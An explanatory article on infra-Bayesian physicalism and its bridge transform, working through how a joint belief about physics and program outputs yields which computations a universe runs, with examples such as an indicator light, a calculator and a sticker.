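# Infra-Bayesian physicalism and the bridge transform: deciding which computations a universe runs

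## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) is a mathematical proposal for deciding which computations a physical universe runs. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, and Alexander Appel published it in late 2021. The user supplies a joint belief about physics and the outputs of computer programs. An operation called the bridge transform then turns it into a belief about which facts about programs the physical world carries. The proposal belongs to agent foundations, the study of ideal reasoners and decision-makers, and borrows from probability theory, decision theory and metaphysics.

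Suppose we have a complete description of a universe, covering every particle at every moment, and want to know whether that universe runs a given program. The description includes a pocket calculator that shows 63 because somebody typed in 7×9, and a sticker on the next desk with "63" printed on it. Hardly anyone would say that the sticker worked out a product. But the description only lists physical details, such as the charge in each transistor and the molecules in the ink, and none of them is labeled "multiplication".

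The calculator and the sticker differ in what they would have shown if the product had been another number. If 7×9 were 42, the calculator would show 42 and the sticker would still show 63. Kosoy gave the general criterion in an April 2022 interview with Daniel Filan on episode 14 of the podcast AXRP. A universe runs a computation when the counterfactuals for the computation's different outputs look different in the physical world. Someone who multiplies in their head also meets this criterion, as does someone who lays out tiles in a seven-by-nine grid, because the number of tiles would have been different if the product had been.

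The criterion asks about false arithmetic, and a record of what physically happens has no entry for that, however complete it is. So somebody has to add a belief about how physics and the outputs of programs hang together. This belief must also leave the product open, because a person who is already certain that 7×9 is 63 has only one case in hand and nothing to compare it with. (Whether a sufficiently contrived belief would find any program in any object is a fair worry, and a later section takes it up.)

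### Why an agent would need the answer

Kosoy and Appel came to the question from naturalised induction, the learning problem of how a reasoner that is part of the world should form beliefs about it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Nate Soares that tried to state the problem formally. In Soares's version, an agent must use its sensory data to infer "a universe which embeds (and computes) the agent". The hard part is "computes", because an agent that wants to find itself in a universe has to know what it would mean for that universe to compute it.

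The usual models avoid the difficulty by treating the agent as separate from its environment. Such an agent is called Cartesian, after Descartes' split between mind and body. It sends actions to the environment, receives observations from it, and states all its hypotheses in terms of these actions and observations. The best-known example is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about what it will observe and gives more weight to shorter ones, a quantitative form of Occam's razor. Each extra bit of description roughly halves a hypothesis's weight.

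Such an agent can't use the laws of physics alone as a hypothesis, because they don't specify what it will observe. Quantum field theory alone doesn't predict which pixels will light up when a camera turns two degrees to the right. The agent also needs a bridge rule, which translates the states of physics into its observations and its actions back into physics. Physicists value short theories, but a bridge rule for a particular camera on a particular robot is long, and Kosoy and Appel think it probably takes more bits than the laws themselves. They add that specifying the interface to a robot is about as hard as specifying one to a clump of dust in outer space, so a Cartesian agent starts with no more reason to expect to be the robot than the dust.

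A Cartesian agent also takes seriously some hypotheses that any physicist would dismiss. Under one such hypothesis, ordinary physics holds until every pixel of the agent's camera goes black, perhaps because someone throws a towel over it, and then the fine-structure constant (which sets the strength of electromagnetism) changes. In the agent's language, "all pixels black" is a very short phrase, so the exception adds few bits and the hypothesis keeps a respectable weight. In the language of physics, the same event involves a complicated object with no fundamental significance, so a law that made an exception for it would be enormously long. The agent can't use experience to rule out the hypothesis beforehand, because it makes the same predictions as ordinary physics until the first time the camera goes dark.

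A Cartesian agent also cannot treat its own existence as evidence, because its hypotheses begin with its first observation and take for granted that there is somebody to observe. Kosoy told Filan that questions about what came before are undefined for it. People do treat their existence as evidence for the theory of evolution, which explains how they came to be here, and they then use the theory to make predictions, such as that heavy use of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. Kosoy and Appel also object that long bridge rules make the agent vulnerable to hostile simulation hypotheses. Of their objections, this one matters most for the AI safety applications discussed much later.

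An obvious reply to the complaint about length is that it should not take many bits to pick out one computer in a universe and say how its camera works. Solomonoff induction, the ideal prediction method on which AIXI rests, makes a number of serious mistakes that grows only in proportion to the length of the correct rule. If the bridge rule adds a thousand bits, the agent makes on the order of a thousand extra mistakes, after which the added length causes no more.

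Kosoy and Appel answer that prediction is the favourable case, and that when an agent must act, the time it needs to learn can grow much faster than the length of the hypothesis. They cite Russo and Van Roy's bound for a standard learning method in simple repeated choices, and infer from it a learning time that grows as the square of the agent's initial uncertainty, measured as entropy. In their starker example, an agent must enter a password of n digits and gets a reward only for the right one. Ten binary digits allow 1,024 passwords and twenty allow more than a million, so doubling the length of the description multiplies the work by about a thousand. Practical algorithms also need more computing time, because they have more hypotheses to evaluate and must evaluate each of them more often.

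This answer shows that extra length can be disastrous, but not quite that the length of a bridge rule is. An agent learns almost nothing from a wrong password, whereas a camera constantly gives it new evidence about how light becomes pixels, so a bridge rule may be much easier to learn than a password of the same length. Kosoy and Appel acknowledged in 2021 that they had no theorem showing that their own kind of agent learns faster. I think the towel example is the better argument because the reply about bits doesn't weaken it. The shorter the description of the exception, the more weight the mad hypothesis gets.

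A second reply is that a sufficiently open-minded Cartesian agent could discover physicalism by itself. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, presumably including one in which the world follows certain laws and AIXI is a program running somewhere in it. Kosoy and Appel point out that this hypothesis must contain the agent's own source code. AIXI is uncomputable, so it has no finite source code. A highly intelligent computable agent has long source code, so the hypothesis starts with a tiny weight. Kosoy later softened this objection, noting that an agent with access to a computer might find a short program there that behaves as the agent does, and could then state the hypothesis briefly.

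Kosoy and Appel propose an alternative that drops the line between agent and world. A hypothesis describes the universe from no particular viewpoint, and the agent, which knows its own source code, searches that universe for places where the code is running. If the universe runs the code on a certain input, the agent expects to see that input. This search replaces the bridge rule, and it requires a general answer to the question about the calculator.

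Infra-Bayesian physicalism changes what the agent values as well as what it believes. A Cartesian agent scores its own actions and observations, which makes it awkward for the agent to care about a stranger it will never meet. An agent that scores physical states directly still needs a bridge rule. If it wants paperclips and learns that the world consists of quantum fields, it needs a rule for finding the paperclips among the fields. Kosoy and Appel therefore attach value to computations, whatever physics runs them. For example, an agent that cares about a person's suffering cares whether the universe runs the computation that amounts to that suffering, in neurons or in silicon.

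This is a premise of the theory, and people who think a simulated chair is not a chair will reject it. Filan asked about a quantum world containing a computer that simulates classical physics, and a classical world containing a computer that simulates quantum physics. Kosoy agreed that, more or less, an agent of this kind could not prefer either world to the other.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

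An agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold a complete and exact description of it. This is a problem for ordinary Bayesian reasoning, which requires a probability for everything. Kosoy's standard example is an endless string of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a pattern and the odd-numbered bits fit nothing the agent has thought of. A Bayesian agent might treat the odd bits as fair coin flips. If a third of them are actually ones, none of the agent's hypotheses is true, and the poor fit on the odd bits can keep the agent from learning the pattern in the even bits.

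The remedy is to assign no single probability to some matters. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. The agent represents it with a set of probability distributions and does not rank them by likelihood. The idea is much older than IBP, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the long history of such models. Kosoy and Appel's earlier theory, infra-Bayesianism, combined the idea with the theory of agents that learn by acting, and IBP takes its name and mathematics from infra-Bayesianism.

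An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions. It works out the expected loss of each option under every distribution in the set and picks the option whose worst expected loss is lowest. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportion. An agent can bet on the colour of the next ball drawn, losing nothing if it is right and 8 if it is wrong, or decline and lose 5 for certain. A Bayesian who puts the chance of red at one half expects to lose 4 on either bet, and so bets. Under Knightian uncertainty the chance of red could be anything from 0 to 1, so each bet has a worst expected loss of 8, and the infra-Bayesian agent declines.

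Now the agent learns that at most 25 of the balls are red. The chance of red is then between 0 and 1/4, and the agent has no reason to favour any value in that range. Betting on black has an expected loss of 8 times the chance of red, which is at most 2. Declining still has a loss of 5, and betting on red still has an expected loss of up to 8. The agent therefore bets on black without settling on a single probability of red.

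The agent gives its hypotheses ordinary probabilities and applies the worst case only within each one, to whatever that hypothesis leaves open. This keeps the rule from making the agent paranoid. A hypothesis on which everything is lost whatever the agent does, such as one where a meteor lands in the next minute, adds the same amount to the loss of every option, so it doesn't affect the choice. Kosoy defends using the worst case rather than an average over the set because it guarantees that, if the truth lies anywhere in the set, the agent does at least as well as the worst-case figure.

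IBP uses sets of contributions, which are slightly looser than distributions. A contribution assigns a non-negative number to each outcome, and the numbers add up to at most one. For the urn, 0.2 on red and 0.8 on black is both a distribution and a contribution, while 0.2 on red and 0.5 on black is only a contribution, with the missing 0.3 assigned to no outcome. Totals below one are needed when the agent supposes something to be true. To suppose that the ball is red, the agent keeps only the contributions that put nothing on black. In the example with 25 red balls, no distribution passes that test, but the contribution with 0.2 on red and 0 on black does.

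An ultracontribution is a non-empty set of contributions that is closed, convex and downward-closed. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member, and downward-closed means that lowering any of a member's numbers, as far as zero, gives another member. For the urn with at most 25 red balls, the ultracontribution is every pair (r, b) with r at most 1/4 and r + b at most 1, where r is the number on red and b is the number on black. If losses are never negative, the extra members don't change the decision, because lowering these numbers can't raise an expected loss. Betting on black still has a worst-case expected loss of 8 × 1/4 = 2.

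### Computational universes and manifest sets

The same tools can represent ignorance about arithmetic. A computational universe is an assignment of an output to every program under consideration, and Γ (gamma) is the set of all such assignments. For example, if program P checks whether 7×9 is greater than 60, program Q checks whether 91 is prime, and each outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no, then Γ has four elements.

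| Computational universe | Output of P | Output of Q |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 |

Only (1,0) is correct, since 7×9 is 63 and 91 is 7×13. The other three are mathematically impossible, but they stay in Γ because an agent that has not done the arithmetic cannot exclude them and because the test for the calculator needs false cases to compare with the true one. Each further yes-or-no program doubles the size of Γ. Some programs never halt and so have no output, but every computational universe assigns them one. Kosoy does not worry about this because no observation could ever contradict the made-up output.

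The manifest set, α (alpha), is the set of computational universes that the physical world does not rule out. A computation is realised if it has the same output in every universe in this set. For example, suppose a world contains a single device, which prints the output of P, and nothing in the world depends on Q. If the device prints 1, this rules out (0,0) and (0,1), leaving a manifest set of (1,0) and (1,1). P is realised because its output is 1 in both remaining universes, but Q is not, because its output differs between them.

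If a second device prints the output of Q, the manifest set shrinks to (1,0) alone and both programs are realised. If the world contains neither device and nothing else that depends on the programs, the manifest set is all of Γ. A smaller manifest set therefore means more computation. The correct computational universe always belongs to the manifest set, because the physical world cannot rule out the programs' actual outputs.

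A manifest set can contain more information than a list of which programs ran. For example, suppose the devices are replaced by a lamp that lights up when P and Q have different outputs. When the lamp is lit, the manifest set consists of (0,1) and (1,0). Neither program is realised, but the world still contains the information that their outputs differ. Kosoy and Appel therefore treat programs "running" as a convenient approximation and work with the sets themselves.

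### From 2021 to 2025

The founding text is *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism: a Formal Theory of Naturalized Induction*, a post by Kosoy and Appel on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. In it, they defined the bridge transform, proved its basic properties for finite sets and built the first loss functions based on it. Their transform could establish that a computation was realised, but never that one was not, so their agents could not want any computation to be absent. Kosoy told Filan that this was the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework.

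The restriction stood for more than three years. In April 2025 Marcus Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which presents IBP as a formal version of computationalist metaphysics, the view that whether something exists depends on whether the universe instantiates a particular computation. Ogren credits Kosoy with the mathematics. The post keeps the 2021 transform, calling it "liberal", and adds a "conservative" one, with which one can conclude that a program is not running.

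## Setting up a hypothesis and applying the bridge transform

Kosoy built the conservative bridge transform from the liberal one, so both begin with the same steps. The user chooses some programs and a set of physical states, writes down a joint belief about them, and applies the liberal version, which Kosoy and Appel call the bridge transform and write as Br.

### Choosing the programs

The user picks a finite set of programs, R, and a finite set of symbols, Σ, that the programs can output. The set of computational universes is Γ = Σ^R, which has kⁿ elements for k symbols and n programs.

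An answer with more than one symbol needs more than one program. For example, the product 7×9 takes six binary digits, so the user can enter six programs that each compute one digit. Γ then has 2⁶ = 64 elements, one for each whole number from 0 to 63. The correct element assigns 1 to all six programs, since 63 in binary is 111111. Because each digit has its own program, a world can contain only part of the answer. If the only relevant device shows whether the product is odd, the manifest set consists of the 32 odd numbers, so the program for the last digit is realised and the other five are not.

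The transform covers only the programs in R, so an agent that wants to find itself in the universe has to include its own source code in R, as one program for every history of actions and observations it could have had. Each program outputs the action the agent would take after that history. For example, an agent might act three times, with two actions to choose from each time and one of two observations between actions. It has 1 possible history before its first action, 4 before its second and 16 before its third, so it needs 21 programs. Γ then has 2²¹ elements, about two million, even if R contains no other programs.

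### Choosing the physical states

The set of physical states, Φ, can be any finite set. Each physical state describes a whole history of the universe, so time needs no separate treatment. In a cellular automaton, a grid of cells whose colours change step by step according to a fixed rule, Φ can contain every way of colouring every cell at every step. For nine cells, two colours and two steps, that makes 2¹⁸ = 262,144 physical states. Most of these states break the automaton's rule, but this is not a problem because the joint belief can assign them zero weight.

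Each hypothesis has its own Φ. One hypothesis might describe the world as quantum fields and another as tables and chairs, and the framework requires no translation between the two. It also doesn't require anyone to mark which parts of a physical state make up a computer or a brain.

The procedure discards Φ at the end, so a reader of the 2021 post asked Kosoy why the agent doesn't simply start with beliefs about the outputs of programs. Kosoy answered that the agent's losses and choices also depend on the manifest set, which beliefs about outputs alone don't determine. The agent could start with beliefs about both together, but it would still need to know how much weight to give each belief. Kosoy thinks the right weights arguably come from preferring simple hypotheses about physics and computation, and then applying the transform to them. Kosoy also allowed that a later formulation might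 do without Φ, though not without the transform.

### Writing the joint belief

A physicalist hypothesis Θ is an ultracontribution on Γ × Φ, the set of pairs (y, x) where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. At least one member of Θ must be a full probability distribution, with total mass one.

The hypothesis has to connect the outputs of programs with physics. Somebody who runs a program on a computer doesn't know what its output will be or what number will appear on the screen, but does know that the two will match. Kosoy told Filan that the method does not work without such connections. They often arise naturally. In the cellular automaton, for example, a program that predicts the colour of a certain cell has different outputs in different computational universes, and each output is paired with the physical histories in which the cell has that colour.

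A hypothesis usually combines total ignorance about the outputs with a rule for how physics depends on them. Total ignorance, written ⊤Γ, is the set of all contributions on Γ. The rule, written ϕ, assigns to each computational universe y a probability distribution ϕ(y) over the physical states. The hypothesis is then Θ = ⊤Γ ⋉ ϕ. It contains every contribution formed by giving the computational universes weights that add up to at most one and dividing each weight among the physical states in the proportions that ϕ specifies. Lowering any of the resulting numbers gives another member of Θ.

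Consider one program that outputs 0 or 1, and a world that contains nothing but an indicator light. If the output is 0, the light is green with probability 0.7 and red with probability 0.3. If the output is 1, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. Here are three members of Θ:

| Weights on outputs 0 and 1 | Output 0, green | Output 0, red | Output 1, green | Output 1, red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
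| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A contribution with all its mass on output 0 belongs to Θ exactly when it puts at most 0.7 on green and at most 0.3 on red. For a contribution with all its mass on output 1, the limits are 0.4 on green and 0.6 on red.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the same steps to an agent in a quantum world. The programs are the agent's own code run on its possible histories, so each computational universe is a policy, a complete plan of what the agent would do. The agent is totally ignorant of its own policy, and this ignorance represents its free will. For each policy, the Born rule, the standard formula of quantum mechanics, gives the probabilities of physical observations.

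A person can write the rule by hand in examples this small. Filan asked whether an agent's designer would also have to specify which physical situations count as which programs. Kosoy answered that the agent starts with a broad range of hypotheses about how, if at all, outputs relate to physics, and that its observations then narrow the range.

### The definition

A candidate answer to what the universe runs is a contribution θ on triples (y, α, x), where y is the correct computational universe, α is the manifest set and x is the physical state. For the light, θ might put 0.2 on the triple (0, {0,1}, green), in which the output is 0, the light is green, and the physical world rules out neither output.

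If the physical world rules out neither y nor y′, then replacing y by y′ while everything physical stays the same should give another situation that the hypothesis permits. If the hypothesis forbids the new situation, the physical world does distinguish y from y′ after all, and the manifest set was too large. Kosoy and Appel's Definition 1.1 makes this exact. A contribution θ belongs to Br(Θ) if and only if it meets two conditions:

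1. supp θ ⊆ elΓ × Φ
2. pr χ (s × id)∗ θ ∈ Θ for every function s: Γ → Γ

Here supp θ is the support of θ, the set of triples on which θ puts some mass, and elΓ is the set of pairs (y, α) with y in α. Condition 1 therefore requires the manifest set to contain the correct computational universe.

Condition 2 is easiest to read from right to left. The remapping s sends each computational universe to another one or to itself. First, (s × id)∗ moves the mass on (y, α, x) to (s(y), α, x), leaving the manifest set and physical state unchanged. Next, χ deletes the mass on every triple in which s(y) lies outside α. Finally, pr drops the manifest set and adds up the masses of triples that agree on the other two entries. The resulting contribution on pairs of a computational universe and a physical state must belong to Θ.

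The deletion limits the test to the manifest set. If the manifest set is {0}, output 1 is already physically ruled out, so it doesn't matter whether the hypothesis would permit output 1 with the same physical state. Without the deletion, a reliable calculator would fail the test, because a remapping could always pair its display with the wrong output. The deletion can also leave a total probability below one, which is another reason to work with contributions.

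If the hypothesis involves no probabilities, a triple (y, α, x) passes with full weight when the hypothesis permits every member of α together with x. In the earlier world of programs P and Q, a single device prints the output of P, so the hypothesis permits exactly the pairs in which the printed digit equals P's output. Suppose the device prints 1. A manifest set containing (0,0) or (0,1) would fail, because some remapping would produce a world in which P outputs 0 and the device prints 1. The largest manifest set that passes consists of (1,0) and (1,1), which agrees with the earlier answer. Smaller sets also pass, because the liberal transform never rules out further computation.

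Checking whether a contribution belongs to Θ can be awkward when probabilities are involved, so *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* restates condition 2 as a comparison of numbers. The comparison uses functions g that assign each pair (y, x) a number between 0 and 1, treated as a loss. Condition 2 holds exactly when, for every such g and every remapping, the remapped candidate's expected loss is no greater than the worst expected loss under Θ. A candidate is disqualified if its loss exceeds that worst case for even one g and one remapping.

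The light has two computational universes and therefore four remappings: one changes nothing, one swaps 0 and 1, one sends everything to 0, and one sends everything to 1. P and Q give four computational universes and 4⁴ = 256 remappings. One of the stranger ones swaps (0,0) with (1,1) and leaves (0,1) and (1,0) alone, so it changes P's output only when P and Q agree.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* remarks that admitting every remapping "doesn't feel fully principled". A computational universe is normally a list of outputs of separate programs, and an arbitrary remapping ignores this structure. The article's results mainly depend on the fact that, for any two computational universes, some remapping takes one to the other, so they might still hold under a narrower definition. Kosoy and Appel justify their definition mostly by the mathematical properties of the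 result, and don't claim to have derived it from the intuition about interchangeable computational universes.

### Applying it to the light

Green is more likely after output 0 than after output 1, so the light gives some information about the output, but one observation doesn't determine it. The program is "not realised" when the manifest set is {0,1}, and the transform should determine how much probability that case can have.

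Suppose the output is 0 and a candidate puts 0.7 on green and 0.3 on red, all with the manifest set {0,1}. If the remapping changes nothing, the masses are within the limits for output 0. If the remapping sends everything to 1, no mass disappears, because the manifest set contains 1, and green with output 1 gets 0.7. Θ allows at most 0.4 there, so the candidate fails.

The excess on green is 0.3. Moving it to the manifest set {0} gives a new candidate:

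| Output | Manifest set | Light | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0,1} (not realised) | green | 0.4 |
| 0 | {0,1} (not realised) | red | 0.3 |
| 0 | {0} (realised) | green | 0.3 |
| 0 | {0} (realised) | red | 0 |

The total mass is still one. A remapping that keeps 0 where it is has no effect, and dropping the manifest sets then leaves 0.7 on green and 0.3 on red, which Θ allows for output 0. A remapping that sends 0 to 1 deletes the 0.3 with the manifest set {0}, because that set doesn't contain 1. This leaves 0.4 on green and 0.3 on red with output 1, within the limits of 0.4 and 0.6. The candidate passes all four remappings, so it belongs to Br(Θ), with 0.7 of its mass on "not realised".

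No candidate can put more than 0.7 of its mass on the manifest set {0,1}, even if it divides that mass between the two outputs. Sending everything to 1 collects all the green mass with this manifest set on output 1, where Θ allows at most 0.4 on green. Sending everything to 0 collects all the red mass with this manifest set on output 0, where Θ allows at most 0.3 on red. The two limits add up to 0.7. The proof in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* applies the same argument to any finite number of physical states, using for each state the remapping to whichever output makes that state less likely.

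Kosoy and Appel state the general result, their Proposition 2.6, in terms of total variation distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. To compute it, take the difference between the two probabilities of each physical state, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the sum. For the light this gives (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. The proposition covers one program with two possible outputs, total ignorance about which is correct, and any rule ϕ. The greatest mass that a member of Br(Θ) can put on "not realised" is then

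1 − d(ϕ(0), ϕ(1)),

where d is the total variation distance. An agent that loses 10 if the program is not realised, and nothing otherwise, therefore has a worst expected loss of 7.

Their Proposition 2.5 interprets the distance as the smallest fraction of the time that the light must consult the program. Suppose the light has two settings. In the "blind" setting, it ignores the program and is green with probability 4/7 and red otherwise. In the "faithful" setting, it is always green for 0 and red for 1. If the light is blind 70% of the time and faithful 30% of the time, it is green with probability 0.7 × 4/7 + 0.3 = 0.7 after output 0, and 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4 after output 1. These are the probabilities in the hypothesis. The proposition also shows that no such mixture can reproduce them if the light consults the program less than 30% of the time.

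However, a light could run the program more often than that. It could run it every time and then randomly alter the result, so that green comes up with probability 0.7 after a 0 and 0.4 after a 1. The two lights have the same statistics, and the hypothesis doesn't specify their internal workings. So 0.7 is only the maximum probability that the program is not run. Br(Θ) also has a full-mass member in which the program is always realised, and members for every value in between. Kosoy told Filan that the overlap of the two distributions determines the probability that the universe runs the program. This is slightly stronger than the theorem, which fixes only one end of the range.

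The sticker and the calculator from the opening example are the extreme cases, if we simplify the question to one with two possible answers:

| System | Physics if the output is 0 | Physics if the output is 1 | Distance | Greatest mass on "not realised" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Indicator light | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Reliable calculator | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

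The sticker looks the same whatever the output, so a candidate can put all its mass on the manifest set {0,1} and pass. A light that flickered at random, independently of the program, would get the same result, since only the difference between the distributions counts. With the calculator, the distributions have no physical state in common. Any mass on {0,1} would land on a display that contradicts the output under at least one of the two remappings. Θ allows no mass there, so the program is certain to be realised.

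An agent can use the same calculation to locate itself in a universe. In Kosoy's example for Filan, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The relevant program is the agent's code with the red room as its input, and the output is a decision to lift its left or right hand. If the physical world would look different depending on which hand the agent lifts, the universe runs the agent's code on that input, so the hypothesis predicts the red room. Otherwise, the agent has no grounds for expecting to see one.

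### Why a single probability distribution fails

These results depend on total ignorance about the output. A Bayesian who hasn't done the arithmetic would more naturally assign probability 0.5 to each of the outputs 0 and 1. Suppose that physics has only one possible state, which has nothing to do with the program. Then, as in the sticker example, the program should be able to count as "not realised".

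As an ultracontribution, the Bayesian's hypothesis consists of the fair-coin distribution and everything below it, so its members put at most 0.5 on each output. A candidate with total mass one must therefore put exactly 0.5 on each. Suppose 0.1 of the mass on output 1 has the manifest set {0,1}. Sending everything to 0 adds this 0.1 to the 0.5 already on output 0, and the resulting 0.6 exceeds the limit. The same happens with the outputs swapped, so a full-mass candidate can put no mass on "not realised". The bridge transform therefore counts the program as running in a world that has no connection with it.

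A fair-coin belief causes trouble because it is a definite claim about the output. It rules out a probability of 0.6 for 0 as well as a probability of 1. Under Definition 1.1, any constraint that a hypothesis places on outputs counts as something the physical world carries. Total ignorance allows every distribution over the outputs, so it places no constraint on them. At the opposite extreme, if a hypothesis is already certain of the output, the program is always realised.

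A range of probabilities gives a result between those for the fair coin and total ignorance. Suppose the hypothesis puts the chance of output 0 anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, and physics is still irrelevant. Sending everything to 0 shows that the mass on {0,1} plus the mass on {0} is at most 0.8. Sending everything to 1 shows the same for {0,1} and {1}. Adding these two limits counts the mass on {0,1} twice, so the total mass plus the mass on {0,1} is at most 1.6. A member with total mass 1 can therefore put at most 0.6 on {0,1}, which means "not realised". Some member reaches this maximum, which equals the width of the range. The width is 0 for the fair coin and 1 for total ignorance.

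Kosoy summarises the result for Bayesian hypotheses as "more or less, all programs are always running". The "more or less" is accurate because Br(Θ) also has members with smaller totals. For the fair coin, one member puts 0.5 on output 0 with the manifest set {0,1} and nothing anywhere else, so its total is only 0.5, all of it on "not realised". It belongs to Br(Θ) because every remapping leaves 0.5 on one output, which is within the limit.

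Such a member can affect a decision, though it rarely does. Suppose an agent loses 4 if the program is realised and 6 if it is not. Under the fair-coin hypothesis, the full-mass members give an expected loss of 4, and the member with half the mass gives 0.5 × 6 = 3. The worst case is therefore 4, as if the program were certain to be running. The half-mass member would change the worst case only if the loss without the program exceeded 8, twice the loss with it. Under total ignorance, the program is not realised in one of the full-mass members, so the worst case is 6.

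The bridge transform constrains how an agent can use statistical expectations about mathematics. Someone who has not computed a distant digit of pi would normally give each of the ten possible digits a probability of one tenth. If a physicalist hypothesis includes that estimate as a single distribution, the transform more or less treats the digit as something the universe has computed. To leave open whether the universe has computed it, the hypothesis has to allow a range of distributions.

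### Transforming a whole prior

An agent usually has many hypotheses. Call them Θ₁, Θ₂ and so on, and write ζ(i) (zeta) for the prior probability of Θᵢ. In Definition 1.2, Kosoy and Appel extend the transform to the whole prior:

Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) = Σᵢ ζ(i) pr Br(Θᵢ)

Here Σᵢ sums over the hypotheses, and pr drops the physical state and keeps the pair (y, α). The agent applies the transform to each hypothesis separately, uses pr to drop that hypothesis's Φ, and averages the results by prior weight. The average of the resulting ultracontributions is the set of all sums formed by taking one member from each, multiplying it by its hypothesis's prior weight, and adding the products.

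For example, suppose the agent gives probability 0.6 to the indicator light and 0.4 to a reliable display. The greatest mass on "not realised" is 0.7 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, so for the prior as a whole it is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.42. The members that go into a sum can assign different outputs to the same program, so the agent may have to guard against a worst case in which the output is 0 if the world contains the light and 1 if it contains the display, even though the program has only one correct output.

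The agent has to drop Φ before averaging because the hypotheses describe physics in different terms. A belief about quantum fields and a belief about tables and chairs have no common set of states to average over. Once the physical states are dropped, every result describes the same things: which computational universe is correct and which ones are consistent with the physical world.

The order of the steps matters even when the hypotheses share a Φ. Suppose a lamp is wired to a program, but the agent doesn't know which way round. The lamp is lit when the program outputs 1 if the wiring is normal, or when it outputs 0 if the wiring is reversed. Under either hypothesis the lamp depends entirely on the program, so the program is realised.

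If the agent first averages the two hypotheses with equal weights, it gets a hypothesis that permits the lamp to be lit half the time whether the output is 0 or 1. The lamp's behaviour then no longer differs between the outputs, so the transform allows all the mass to lie on "not realised". Definition 1.2 avoids this error by applying the transform before averaging. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* shows that averaging first can lose information but never creates any. If each physical state also records which hypothesis it belongs to, averaging first gives the same result as transforming first.

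The definition takes the prior weights as given. Kosoy told Filan that the weights should favour simple hypotheses, but the 2021 post did not define such a prior. Kosoy suggested adapting the prior behind Solomonoff induction, which builds its hypotheses from Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The adapted version would use oracle machines, which can also consult an outside source of answers. Because the prior would assign no probabilities to those answers, they would supply the Knightian uncertainty that the bridge transform needs.

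## Reading the answer and checking it

The bridge transform returns an ultracontribution, and the manifest sets in it show what the universe computes. In small examples, a user can read these sets by eye. Kosoy and Appel also proved several results that can be used to check the answer.

### Reading a manifest set

Take the programs P and Q again, with correct outputs 1 and 0. The manifest set must include the correct universe (1,0), and it may include any of the other three, which makes eight possible sets:

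| Manifest set | What the world rules out | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | every other universe | P and Q both realised |
| (1,0), (1,1) | P outputs 0 | only P realised |
| (1,0), (0,0) | Q outputs 1 | only Q realised |
| (1,0), (0,1) | equal outputs | neither realised, outputs differ |
| (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | both output 0 | neither realised, at least one 1 |
| (1,0), (0,0), (0,1) | both output 1 | neither realised, at least one 0 |
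| (1,0), (0,0), (1,1) | P outputs 0 and Q outputs 1 | neither realised, P at least as large as Q |
| all four | nothing | neither realised |

A program counts as realised if its output is the same throughout the set, as P's is in the second row. The fourth row is for the lamp that lights up when the outputs differ. There, anyone who learned one output could work out the other. Kosoy and Appel call this entanglement, though it is unrelated to quantum entanglement.

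A list of realised programs can represent only four of these eight sets, if the last row counts as an empty list. With three binary programs, there are 128 possible manifest sets but only eight possible lists.

Whether a device realises a program can depend on the programs' outputs. Suppose an alarm sounds when at least one of the two programs outputs 1. Since P outputs 1, the alarm sounds. This rules out only (0,0), so neither program is realised. If both outputs had been 0, the alarm would have stayed silent. Only (0,0) is compatible with silence, so the alarm would have realised both programs.

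A single program can be partly realised if it has more than two possible outputs. Suppose a program computes the day of the week for some distant date, and a sign shows only that the date falls on a weekend. The manifest set then contains Saturday and Sunday. Ogren points out that people often have this kind of partial knowledge. A straight man who dislikes getting wet can tell, without computing the experience in full, that he wouldn't enjoy a kiss from another man in a thunderstorm.

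When the universe is probabilistic, the answer is spread over several manifest sets. Suppose the lamp is lit with probability 0.9 when the outputs differ and 0.1 when they agree. The set of all four universes can then have at most 0.1 of the mass with the lamp lit, because that is the probability of a lit lamp when the outputs agree. It can have at most 0.1 with the lamp dark, because that is the probability of a dark lamp when they differ. A full-mass member that reaches both limits can put the remaining 0.8 on {(1,0), (0,1)} with the lamp lit. The user can read this as a world that carries the difference between the outputs at least 80% of the time and need never realise either program. The 80% is a minimum because the liberal transform also always allows smaller manifest sets.

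### Checks on a single answer

If the user drops the manifest sets from the answer, the original belief should come back. This is Proposition 2.1:

pr Br(Θ) = Θ,

where pr keeps the computational universe and the physical state. The transform adds a belief about what the world computes and leaves the rest alone. For example, the hypothesis about the sticker allows either output. If a user transforms it and finds output 0 in every triple, the user has made a mistake.

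The proof in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* starts with any member of Θ and pairs each computational universe y with the manifest set {y}. The result passes every remapping, because a remapping either leaves y alone or moves it outside {y}, which deletes the mass. So every member of Θ is the projection of some member of Br(Θ). Conversely, the remapping that changes nothing deletes nothing, so the projection of every member of Br(Θ) is in Θ by condition 2 of the definition.

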